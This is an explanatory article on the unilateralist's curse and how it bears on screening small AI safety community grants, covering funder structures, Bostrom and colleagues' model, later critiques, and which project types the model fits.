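# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Screening of AI Safety Community Projects for Harm

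## Independent projects, small grants and the fear of doing harm

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone, based on their own estimate of its value. If nine out of ten people judge the action a mistake but the tenth overrates it, it happens anyway. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) introduced the term in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, with dangerous pathogens and climate engineering in mind. Funders in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, have since applied it to much smaller projects, such as student groups, video channels and courses. They worry that a badly run project can do harm as well as waste money, and that a field with many independent funders will fund such projects even when most of those funders see the danger.

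Besides research groups and policy institutes, the AI safety field includes community projects that recruit, teach, connect or speak for people concerned with AI safety. Established organisations run some of these projects. Others are run by one or two people working independently, perhaps students or people changing careers, who need funding for a few months' rent, a room or some video editing before they can find out whether the project works.

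Grants for independent projects can be tiny. *Where regrantors give*, a public ledger of grants that individual experts make through the funding platform Manifund, lists $3,000 for a group called AI Safety Los Angeles, about $5,000 in two instalments for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference, about $500 for free books, and $10,000 for a musical. A year of someone's work costs more. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a well-known source of small grants, once published fictionalised versions of applications close to its cut-off, including one for $50,000 to fund a year of community building across Southeast Asia. EA Funds, the programme that housed the fund, says a first cheque of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs.

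### Who can say yes

EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the departing managers recalled that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, whereas several grantmakers now run high-volume programmes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles thirteen funders as of 1 November. Some of the largest take no unsolicited applications, so a stranger with a small community project has fewer funders to apply to.

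ACX Grants also belongs on that list, though it is not in the bulletin. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs the programme with about $200,000 a year of his own money, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) he invited other donors to add to it. The programme considers AI safety on the same footing as other subjects, and has funded work on asteroid hunting and peanut butter. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists the latest winners.

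| Funder | Recent scale | Who can approve a small request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026 | Staff, through an open call covering groups, events, training and media | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63.13 million recommended in the 2026 main round | A panel of evaluators, or one of about 40 people who hold budgets for fast grants | Manifund |
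| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million expected from its first round | Funders advised by evaluators, or one invited "direct grantor" | Manifund |
| BlueDot Impact | $9.15 million across 1,276 grants, nearly all in 2026 | Staff, in five days on average for requests up to $20,000 | Manifund |
| Manifund | $7.05 million from January to October 2026 | One "regrantor" with a personal budget, or any donor | Manifund |
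| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start with | A small team under one full-time head | EA Funds |
| ACX Grants | 42 grants from 654 applications in 2025 | Alexander, with help from evaluators | Astral Codex Ten |

An applicant needs approval from only one of anyone on that list, and sometimes a single person makes the decision. Manifund (2025) gives each regrantor an independent budget of $100,000 or more and relies on that regrantor's expertise to decide how to spend it. Three regrantors separately gave about $8,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the same TikTok channel on AI safety, without needing each other's agreement. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and elsewhere, so a proposal that one group has passed over can reach another with little extra work for the applicant.

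The funders' opinions are not all independent, though. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and in 2026 he also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the other half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and pledged $10 million to the Lightcone Commons round. The two funds also share evaluators, since Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares appear both in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and on the evaluator list for Lightcone Commons. If a few people's views carry weight in several funds, then seven funders looking at a proposal create fewer than seven separate chances of a mistake, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

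### A request for $20,000

Suppose a recent graduate asks for $20,000 to brief legislative staff on AI risk in a country where nobody has yet approached them about it. The money would cover a few months of living costs and travel to the capital. The graduate knows the arguments well but has never worked in politics.

The case is invented but plausible. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten gave $30,000 towards a team that writes scenarios about advanced AI and explains them to European Union policymakers, and $65,000 to Good Ancestors Australia, which works with members of parliament and their staff. The Australian group grew out of a grant that Alexander made in 2021 to a commenter on his blog who was starting policy work there. He now calls it one of the country's most influential AI safety organisations. He is judging his own grantee, and people write less enthusiastically about beginners who failed,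 but the example shows that a grant to someone almost unknown can lead to a working organisation.

The usual tool for weighing such a request is expected value, which means listing the ways the project could turn out, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding up the results. Funders of early-stage work use this reasoning to justify a high failure rate. EA Funds expects most grants from its new fund to return little or nothing, and counts on an occasional large success to make up for them. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives an example of such a success. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and Coefficient Giving backed the merged organisation with $160 million. Manifund treats the original grant like a stake in a start-up, values it at $7.6 million today,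 and concludes that this is more than the regranting programme has ever spent. The valuation is generous, Manifund was raising money at the time, and funds raised are not the same as risk reduced. Still, it seems right that one large success can outweigh many failed grants.

The reasoning overlooks that a grant can do harm as well as achieve nothing. Some work can only waste resources. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a novelist whom nobody wants to publish, who has only wasted some time. A harmful grant, besides using up money and time, leaves the world worse than if the project had never run. The chance of that is the project's downside risk.

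A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Say a funder would happily pay $400,000 for a legislature whose staff understand AI risk, and gives the graduate a 15 percent chance of bringing that about. If every other outcome is worth nothing, the expected value of the grant is

0.15 × $400,000 − $20,000 = $40,000.

The briefings might also go so badly that the staff won't listen to anyone else who raises the subject, which is known as poisoning the well. If that would cost $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening, the funder has to subtract another $50,000, which makes the grant $10,000 worse than doing nothing. The grant breaks even at a 4 percent chance.

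So a funder who thinks the risk is 3 percent should fund the project, but one who thinks it is 5 percent should refuse. Nobody can tell 3 percent from 5 percent in a case like this, because there is no set of similar briefings in similar countries to count. Sensible people who agree about everything else will reach different decisions, and since one funder's approval is enough for the project to go ahead, whoever has the lowest estimate of the risk decides for all of them.

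### Compared with what?

A project's downside risk depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between the world with the project and the world without it. Nobody can observe both worlds. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. The student visibly helps, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and the pedestrian loses the better care that an experienced doctor would have given.

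If a retired parliamentary clerk with better contacts would have given the same briefings two years later, the graduate could do net harm even if everyone in the room learns something. If nobody else would have come for a decade, fairly clumsy briefings could still be well worth the money. The fact that nobody has yet approached these staff is therefore a reason both for and against funding the briefings, because the graduate may be filling a real gap but will also be making the field's first impression.

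The effect of a funder's decision depends on what other funders would do. If BlueDot would have paid for the briefings anyway, a grant from Coefficient Giving changes little except who pays. Similarly, if a funder turns the graduate down because of the downside risk and another funder says yes the following week, the first has prevented nothing and has only kept its own name off the project. Careful screening for downside risk by one funder therefore does little by itself to protect the field.

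80,000 Hours thinks the risk of doing harm varies a lot by field. It regards global health as fairly safe to work in because the field is enormous and has an established reputation. It suggests that policy and strategy for advanced AI may be the riskiest area it recommends, because outsiders dispute that the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves coordinating groups whose interests conflict. The graduate's briefings closely fit that description. But the ranking is based on the organisation's judgement and its own early mistakes rather than on data, so it is a reason to look carefully at the proposal and hardly a reason to reject it.

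Funders do act on worries of this kind. The company that administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds said in 2026 that it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, and it asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. But "too risky" can also mean risky for the funder rather than for the field. In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing manager wrote that many of the most exciting grants had brought legal complications, or reputational risks for effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Another funder with different lawyers could reasonably ignore risks of this kind. An applicant who gets a short refusal can't tell which kind of risk the funder meant.

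### Where the idea came from

Bostrom and colleagues published their working paper in 2013 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They opened with three imaginary cases. In the first, a group of scientists has accidentally made HIV airborne and disagrees about publishing, and one of them mentions it at a conference. In the second, twenty nations could each cool the planet with sulphate aerosols; nineteen decide against it, and the last goes ahead. In the third, a player on a sports team gives away the coach's surprise party. They also gave a real case in which acting was clearly a mistake, that of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for the hunting. They compared the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. As a remedy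 they proposed the principle of conformity, which holds that people in such situations should act alone, or block alone, less often, by enough to remove the bias.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg submitted the journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), to *Social Epistemology* in November 2014, and it was published in January 2016. It has more examples than the 2013 paper, among them the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who at first kept quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction but told his colleagues once war broke out. A later critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the 2013 paper had admitted an awkward implication, that Galileo perhaps ought to have obeyed the Church, and that the 2016 article drops this along with most of the discussion of what science owes to mavericks. The cut seems a pity for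 community projects, since the people who start them are so often outsiders whom established figures doubt. The article does keep Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a case of unilateral action that did good. Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, published a reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), that April.

From there the idea passed into effective altruism's general advice, though it is hard to say exactly when. EA Concepts' glossary entry *Unilateralist's Curse* is undated, but it cites a Wikipedia article from 2016, so it dates from that year or later. In February 2018, Gregory Lewis asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox was a case of the curse. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, includes his article in its reading list on the subject.

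80,000 Hours applied the idea to people choosing careers and starting projects, which would include the graduate with the briefings. The current version of its guide, which dates from after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, keeps the HIV example and then describes a field of ten people who each estimate the value of a risky initiative. 80,000 Hours advises readers to hold back when most of their field would disagree. The guide also covers more ordinary mistakes, such as hiring too fast or pitching donors before thinking through the objections.

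## The unilateralist's curse: why the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom and colleagues use a small mathematical model to describe the same situation as the 80,000 Hours guide's example of a field of ten people. The model focuses on how likely it is that somebody will go ahead with a project that is in fact harmful.

In the model, any of N people can carry out a project alone. The project's true value, V*, is its net effect on the common good. Everyone wants the project to happen if V* is positive and not if it is negative, but nobody knows V*. Each person has only an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if that estimate is positive. The errors are independent, so knowing one person's error does not help predict another's.

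The most sensible reading of a grant's "true" value, before anything has happened, is the expected value that someone would reach if they had all the funders' evidence and made no mistakes with it.

Suppose the project is harmful and V* is −1. Someone will wrongly go ahead only if their error is bigger than +1, because a smaller error leaves the estimate below zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no bigger than x. One person then rightly refuses with probability F(1), or in general F(−V*), and wrongly acts with probability

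p = 1 − F(−V*).

The project fails to happen only if all N people refuse. Since their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of N refusals is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one person acts, so the chance that the harmful project happens is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is then 0.841, so a single person goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 49.9 percent with four people, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten. The paper describes the chance as "passing 50%" at four people, but it is still slightly below that. As more people are added, the chance approaches 100 percent, unless errors have a maximum size and the project's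 harm exceeds it.

The $20,000 grant for the graduate who wants to brief legislative staff broke even at a 4 percent chance of poisoning the well, and each extra percentage point of risk lowered its value by $10,000. Suppose the real risk is 5 percent, so that the grant is worth −$10,000, and funders' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The grant's value is then one standard deviation below zero, or V* = −1. Any one funder refuses 84 percent of the time, but if the graduate can apply to seven, at least one says yes 70 percent of the time. One percentage point is a small error for a risk on which nobody has data. If the standard deviation is two points, a single funder says yes 31 percent of the time, and at least one of the seven does so 92 percent of the time.

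### Mildly bad projects do most of the damage

The table below shows the chances for other values of V*, using the same formula. The last column shows the average harm per project of that kind, which is the chance for five funders multiplied by the size of the harm.

| True value | One funder | Five funders | Ten funders | Average harm, five funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46% | 95% | 99.8% | 0.10 |
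| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | 0.42 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.02 |

The average harm is greatest for projects near −1, which are bad enough to matter but close enough to zero for a competent judge to get wrong. A project at −0.1 almost always finds a backer but does very little harm. A project at −3 would do great harm, but almost nobody misjudges it by enough to fund it. With ten funders, the average harm peaks slightly further from zero, at about −1.2.

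By the same arithmetic, having more independent funders makes a good project more likely to be funded. A single funder would turn down a project worth +0.5 in 31 percent of cases, while five funders would all turn it down in only 0.3 percent. Any assessment of whether a field has too many independent funders should also count the good projects that get funded because there are several.

The result that very bad projects rarely get through holds only when people's estimates are close together. With five funders, a project at −3 is almost always stopped if the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation is 3, at least one of them funds it 58 percent of the time. Armstrong argues that the curse is worse for tail risks, meaning small chances of extremely bad outcomes, because people have little data on them and have to rely on theoretical models, so their views diverge widely. The result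 therefore gives little reassurance about a project whose possible harm is both huge and hard to estimate.

### The highest estimate and the middle one

The winner's curse also comes from letting the highest estimate decide. When several companies bid to drill an offshore tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them, their average estimate may be about right, but the winner's is probably too high. The expected overestimate grows with the number of bidders. If errors are normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above.

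In the unilateralist's curse, the highest estimate determines whether something happens at all, rather than who gets it, as in an auction. The loss also falls on everyone in the field. An oil company that overbids wastes its own money, whereas a funder who overrates the graduate's briefings makes the audience less receptive to every other group.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that if each member of a jury is right more often than not, and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. If five funders assess a project with V* = −1 and each is right 84 percent of the time, a majority vote gets it wrong 3 percent of the time. If each can fund the project alone, the group gets it wrong 58 percent of the time. The people, evidence and errors are the same in both cases, but the other funders can outvote one funder's large overestimate only when the decision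 requires a majority.

So the curse can affect a group of people who are neither selfish nor biased. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all. Selfishness would add a separate problem, since someone might then go ahead with a project they knew to be harmful. People's errors in judging the project average zero, and each person is as likely to underrate it as to overrate it.

Optimism makes the curse worse, and a footnote in the 2013 version by Bostrom and colleagues considers the effect of pessimism. Pessimism can offset the curse in a small group, but the chance of a mistake still rises as people join. If every funder underrates projects by half a standard deviation, a single funder backs the project at −1 only 7 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten funders backs it is 50 percent.

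High reliability also helps less than one might expect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an undated essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have morally important experiences, describes a hypothetical case in which ten organisations must decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue. Each is right 90 percent of the time. Nine correctly decide to wait, but the tenth goes ahead. The chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is 65 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent would require each to be right about 99 percent of the time. In another version, starting the campaign takes at least two organisations. The chance of a mistaken campaign then falls to 26 percent, which is still much higher than one would want.

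The model also covers actions that can be reversed. The curse is milder for these, but reversing a mistake still takes money, and some harm may happen before anyone notices. Two parties who disagree may even keep undoing each other's work.

The opposite of the curse is the spoiler case, in which any one person can block an action, so good actions happen too rarely. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. The veto in the United Nations Security Council is an example.

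### Shared mistakes and different aims

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the funders' errors are independent. Funders in AI safety share donors and evaluators, and they presumably hear many of the same arguments. Suppose half the variance in each funder's error comes from a source they all share, such as a mistaken idea of how legislative staff react to enthusiastic amateurs. The chance that at least one of the seven funds the graduate's briefings then falls from 70 percent to 48 percent, which is what it would be with slightly fewer than four independent funders. One half is only a guess, but realistic overlap seems to weaken the curse without removing it.

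Overlap also has a drawback, because funders who share a mistake are likely to all approve a project, and asking one another for advice won't reveal the mistake.

The model also assumes that every disagreement is about facts. Suppose one funder thinks angry public argument about AI is harmful and another thinks the field needs it. If they share a goal and predict different effects on it, one of them is wrong and the model applies. But the second funder may want something else, such as a halt to AI development almost regardless of the damage to the field's relations with companies. Then there is no V* for both to estimate, and the second funder's choice doesn't come from an unlucky error. The first funder may still object to the harms of someone else's choice, but pooling their estimates would not settle that objection.

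Bostrom and colleagues raised this problem about one of their own examples. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, they wondered whether Galileo's dispute with the Church counted, partly because they doubted that everyone involved cared only about the common good. Funders in AI safety probably share more goals than Galileo and the Church did, but how many more depends on the project, since two funders can want the same things from a reading group and quite different things from a protest.

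Another assumption behind the formula is that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out. The digital minds essay points out that people with poor judgement are more likely to act alone, and will probably carry out the project less well. That would make the curse more harmful than the formula implies, because the project would be worth least in the cases where it goes ahead.

### What other people's inaction reveals

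The people in the model consider only their own estimates, though each could learn something from the fact that nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what would happen if they took that fact into account.

The post keeps the airborne HIV example and simplifies the model. Each scientist either writes a paper about the discovery or stays silent, and one paper is enough to make it public. Beforehand, publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist forms an impression of which it is without learning what the others think. These impressions are independent, and all have the same better-than-even chance of being correct. Everyone gains equally from a correct outcome.

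The choice of a scientist with a favourable impression matters only if everyone else stays silent, since otherwise somebody else will write the paper, so that is the only case the scientist needs to consider. If the others follow their own impressions, their silence means that all of them formed unfavourable ones.

If impressions are right 75 percent of the time, each unfavourable impression triples the odds that publication is bad. In a group of seven, the scientist's own favourable impression cancels one of the six unfavourable ones. The remaining five make the odds 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, that publication is bad. The scientist should therefore stay silent, even though their own evidence favours publication. So in any group of three or more, "act on your own impression" is not an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where nobody could do better by changing only their own.

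But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and their silence is no longer evidence of anything. The scientist then has only the favourable impression to go on, and should publish. The way out is for each person with a favourable impression to act with a certain probability, set so that the others' silence is just informative enough to leave that person indifferent between acting and not acting. When being wrong in either direction is equally bad and impressions are 75 percent accurate, that probability is about 15 percent in a group of fifteen and 31 percent in a group of seven.

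Randomising sounds like odd advice, and it works only moderately well. If seven people follow their impressions, a bad project goes ahead 87 percent of the time and a good one almost always does. If they randomise in the way described, the bad project goes ahead 43 percent of the time, but the good one fails to go ahead 16 percent of the time. As more people join, these two figures settle at about 42 and 19 percent.

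If good and bad projects are equally common, these seven reasoners, who are perfectly rational but don't communicate, make the wrong decision 29 percent of the time. Any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25 percent of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong 7 percent of the time.

The mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any juror can prevent a conviction, just as any funder can bring about a grant. The paper shows that when jurors think strategically, requiring unanimity may produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury can even be more likely to convict an innocent person. A wrongful conviction corresponds to a good project that nobody funds. If each funder is 75 percent accurate, the chance of this rises from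 11 percent with three strategic funders to 16 percent with seven.

The post's author accepts the paper's formal result and points out that Bostrom and colleagues discuss much of this themselves, so the post is not a rebuttal, despite its title. They claimed only that trouble follows "if each agent acts on her own personal judgment". One remedy they proposed is for people to estimate a project's value assuming that theirs is the most favourable estimate in the group, which in practice means setting a higher bar for acting. The 2013 paper even includes a small version of the post's example, in which a green light is right 75 percent of the time and people do best by acting on only some of the green lights they see.

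An addendum to the paper, Armstrong's (2012) *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, also proved that if identical people share a goal and cannot communicate, their best common strategy is an equilibrium. Nobody who wants the best for the group has a reason to depart from it alone.

So the post restates one of the paper's remedies and shows more of the working. It usefully shows that well-meaning people can avoid the curse by thinking carefully enough, though it is often discussed as if they can't. It also shows how much error remains after careful thought, which is a good reason to prefer talking to each other.

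### Do people reason like this?

Whether the simple model describes real funders is therefore an empirical question. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could manage the full calculation, which requires some idea of how many others could act, how accurate they are and how far their evidence overlaps. A funder would also need to know whether the others had looked at the proposal, because silence from someone who never received it is not evidence about its merits.

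The LessWrong post cites more hopeful evidence. In an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, individual members of mock juries did respond to the strategic logic of unanimity, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. Hendricks and colleagues found that companies bidding in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse.

Professional bidders may not be the best comparison for people who give away money in their spare time. The most direct evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games for laypeople. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of the games, sets out the rules. A prize is in one of two boxes, and the group opens box A unless at least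 one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private hint of known reliability, between 51 and 100 percent, and decides without consulting the others.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more. This is close to how people behave in the simple model. The researchers also found that people dislike being the only one responsible for a bad result, which the model leaves out. This dislike sometimes stopped them from acting even when acting looked worthwhile, but they still usually acted alone too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this dislike reduced the excess.

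It is hard to say which description fits a grantmaker. A regrantor with a personal budget might strongly fear blame, because their name is attached to each grant. But several dozen people can now approve a small AI safety grant, and most such grants don't feel momentous. The experiments suggest that people are too quick to say yes under these conditions.

Research on auctions supports this. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) review laboratory experiments in which the winner's curse persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In one study they cite, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their jobs, did no better than students. That study concluded that the curse is probably strongest when a market is new, when participants come and go, and when many take part too rarely to learn.

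Much AI safety funding looks like that, with programmes less than a year old and individual regrantors who make a handful of grants. Funders also get worse feedback than bidders. A company that overpays for an oil tract eventually finds out how much oil there was, but a funder may never hear that a legislative aide stopped answering emails about AI because of a project it funded.

People learn more from refusals they can see than from ones they have to imagine. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) builds a theory around that difference. In one of its examples, a trade goes through only if both players accept. The first player has information that the second lacks, and accepts only when the trade is bad for the second. If they decide at the same time, the second player in the theory accepts without considering what the first player's acceptance would mean. If the second player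 sees the first accept before deciding, the second realizes the trade is bad and refuses.

Laboratory auctions fit the pattern, since bidders make the mistake less often when they can watch others drop out than when they submit sealed bids. A funder who has to imagine that six colleagues silently declined will probably give this too little weight, but should do better after reading their refusals.

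### When institutions catch the mistake

Armstrong, replying to the journal article in 2016, agreed with its argument, which he said "has the advantage of being true". He doubted that it often matters in practice, because institutions often stop a bad decision even when the person making it has reasoned poorly.

Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that might have side effects. Many other researchers are running similar searches, so on the simple model this one should worry about being the most optimistic. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because doing so carries little risk, the decision that could hurt someone comes later, and drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects.

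He treats entrepreneurs similarly. Most people think a given start-up will fail, and they are mostly right, but a market economy needs founders who try anyway. International negotiation also weakens the curse, because a country that wants to cool the planet would have to argue its case to other countries and hear their estimates before acting.

The curse therefore matters most where no later check can correct the first decision. Armstrong lists tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies as such cases. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch a harmful pollutant, so the designer's own judgement was the only safeguard. With new technologies, he says, a very large company can reach so many people with a product that regulators find it hard to withdraw later. A small company has less need to worry, because regulators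 can still step in. He thought future AI would combine all three dangers.

That last remark is about the technology, and it does not follow that every AI safety project belongs in the same class. A student group is more like the small company, since its university or funder can close it down after a bad term. The graduate's briefings are harder to place, because there is no further testing before the first meeting affects the staff's opinion of the field, and a funder who later withdraws the money cannot undo that effect.

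## Which community projects the model fits

Most of the standard examples of the unilateralist's curse are much bigger than a community project. The EA Wiki, an encyclopedia on the EA Forum, lists geoengineering, the introduction of rabbits to Australia, and leaks about weapons technology. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds research that makes viruses more dangerous and, on a smaller scale, telling people how a mystery film ends. In each case, any one of several people can act alone, and the result affects everyone else.

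Many community projects lack at least one of these features, and the curse is then a weaker reason to refuse them. To see how far it applies, a founder or funder can turn the model's assumptions into questions about the project:

- Could several people do this same thing, or only similar things?
- Is one of them enough to bring about the effect?
- Would the effect be the same whoever did it?
- Do these people want the same outcome?
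- Have the others considered it and decided against it?

The digital minds essay has a similar checklist and says the conditions only need to hold approximately. It adds the condition that the action must matter a lot to the shared goal, which rules out many small projects.

### The same opportunity or a similar one

The N in the formula for the curse is the number of people who could carry out the same project. Fifty students at fifty universities who are each thinking of starting a reading group don't make N fifty, because each is deciding about a different group.

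Suppose, pessimistically, that every one of these groups would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the students' errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each student wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time, so the field gets about eight bad groups. If all fifty students instead had the same harmful document and each decided whether to release it, the chance of its release would be 99.98 percent. Adding students doesn't change the error rate for reading groups, but each extra person with the document makes its release more likely.

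It would still be better if the eight bad groups didn't exist, and the students who start them will on average have overrated their plans. But this is ordinary over-optimism, which affects a person deciding alone as much as one of many people who could each act.

The digital minds essay says that letting anyone act can even be an advantage when the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, or when the person who acts bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits. With open-source software, for example, anyone can publish a better program, and a worse one does little damage because people can keep using the old one. Free reading lists and course materials work in much the same way.

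### Founders and funders

The assumption that an action has the same value whoever takes it rarely holds for community projects. Suppose nine graduates consider briefing legislative staff on AI risk and decide against it because they have no contacts. If a retired parliamentary clerk then goes ahead, all ten may have decided correctly, because briefings by the clerk are a different and better project.

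The model assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who goes ahead with it. The same graduate gives the same briefings whether BlueDot or a Manifund regrantor pays for them, apart from any advice or conditions attached to the money. Seven funders reading one application therefore fit the model better than seven people who might each give the briefings.

A 2022 EA Forum introduction to the curse, written for people in AI safety and community building, gives grantmakers deciding separately on the same project as one example. Another example shows why it matters whether the actors share aims. Four organisations could each deploy an AI as capable as a human across most tasks. In one version, they put the chance that it kills everyone at 90, 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, and the organisation with the lowest estimate deploys it. In the other, all four put the chance at 0.1 percent, but one thinks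 extinction is only as bad as the deaths of the people now alive, and decides that the benefits to survivors justify the risk. The introduction describes both versions as the curse, but only the first fits the model, because in the second the organisations agree about the facts and disagree about how bad extinction would be.

### Four projects compared

The table below applies the first four questions to the legislative briefings and three other projects.

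| Project | Could several people do the same thing? | Is one enough? | Same value whoever does it? | Shared aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University reading group | Few, since each university has its own | Yes, but the effect is local | No | Mostly |
| Legislative briefings | A handful of people, or several funders | Yes, for the first impression | No for founders, nearly for funders | Mostly |
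| Public campaign in the field's name | Yes, almost anyone | Only if the public notices | Partly | Often not |
| Publication of a sensitive idea | Yes, anyone who has the idea | Yes | Nearly | Varies |

The model fits the reading group worst. Students who dislike the group stop coming, and next year's organisers can run it differently or start again. Several funders could pay for the same group, so a weak group will probably get funded, but it would do little harm.

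That would change if the groups stopped being separate. Choosing a curriculum that every group in a country copies is a single decision with a shared effect, even though each meeting still has ten students. A group's decisions also have a shared effect if the group is a whole computer science department's only contact with AI safety.

The briefings are harder to classify. In a small country, perhaps five or six people could give them, and any one of them can use up the staff's first meeting with the field. But much depends on how the graduate gives them. A seminar for every office in the legislature uses up all the first meetings at once. If the graduate starts with one office, asks a friendly staff member how it went, and only then approaches the others, a bad first meeting still leaves most of the opportunity, though not all of it, because staff talk to each other. A funder could reasonably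 refuse the seminar and pay for the single visit.

Anybody can run a public campaign that claims to speak for "AI safety", because nobody owns the name. The 2022 introduction gives the example of an extreme personal protest outside the White House, which needs no one's permission and could make the whole field look fanatical, with a slim chance of doing good. Most campaigns by unknown people go unnoticed, however, and in those cases one person isn't enough to have much effect. The curse applies only if a campaign is conspicuous enough to affect how the public sees everyone else in the field.

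People may also agree that a campaign is a good idea but disagree about when to start it. The digital minds essay gives four examples: starting an AI rights movement, making digital minds a regular issue in national politics, lobbying for legislation, and picking fights with people who are indifferent or hostile. Any of these could cause a backlash if it came too early.

The date then replaces the estimate of value in the original model. Suppose ten organisations each estimate the best date for a campaign, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one year. If each starts on its chosen date, the first will on average start about a year and a half too soon. With only two organisations, the first will on average be about seven months early. Each of the ten would do well to wait past its chosen date, unless delay is very harmful, as it may be in AI safety.

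The campaign fits the model less well on aims, because people who want to halt AI development may welcome effects that others in the field would regret.

Publishing a sensitive idea fits the model best. It poses an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. One blog post is enough to release the idea, deleting the post doesn't make readers forget it, and the information is about equally dangerous whoever posts it. For example, if someone works out a cheap way to remove the safeguards from an AI model, they and anyone else who has worked it out can each publish it.

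Bostrom and colleagues give the historical case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each kept it secret. The staff argued that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, and that ending it was worthwhile even though it would help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. The paper leaves open whether the staff were wrong.

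The case fits the model very well on opportunity and effect, but less well on the other questions. A government has selfish reasons to keep a weapon to itself, so a magazine can infer little from the silence of four governments about whether publication would be good for the world. If five AI safety researchers each withheld the same discovery because they thought it dangerous, their silence would be much better evidence. But they may not know about each other, and asking around could reveal the discovery.

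### The argument over the EA Hotel

People in effective altruism have argued about how often the curse applies to ordinary projects. The best example is an exchange about the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which offered people a cheap place to live while they worked on projects they thought would do good. Critics worried that it would support people with harmful plans.

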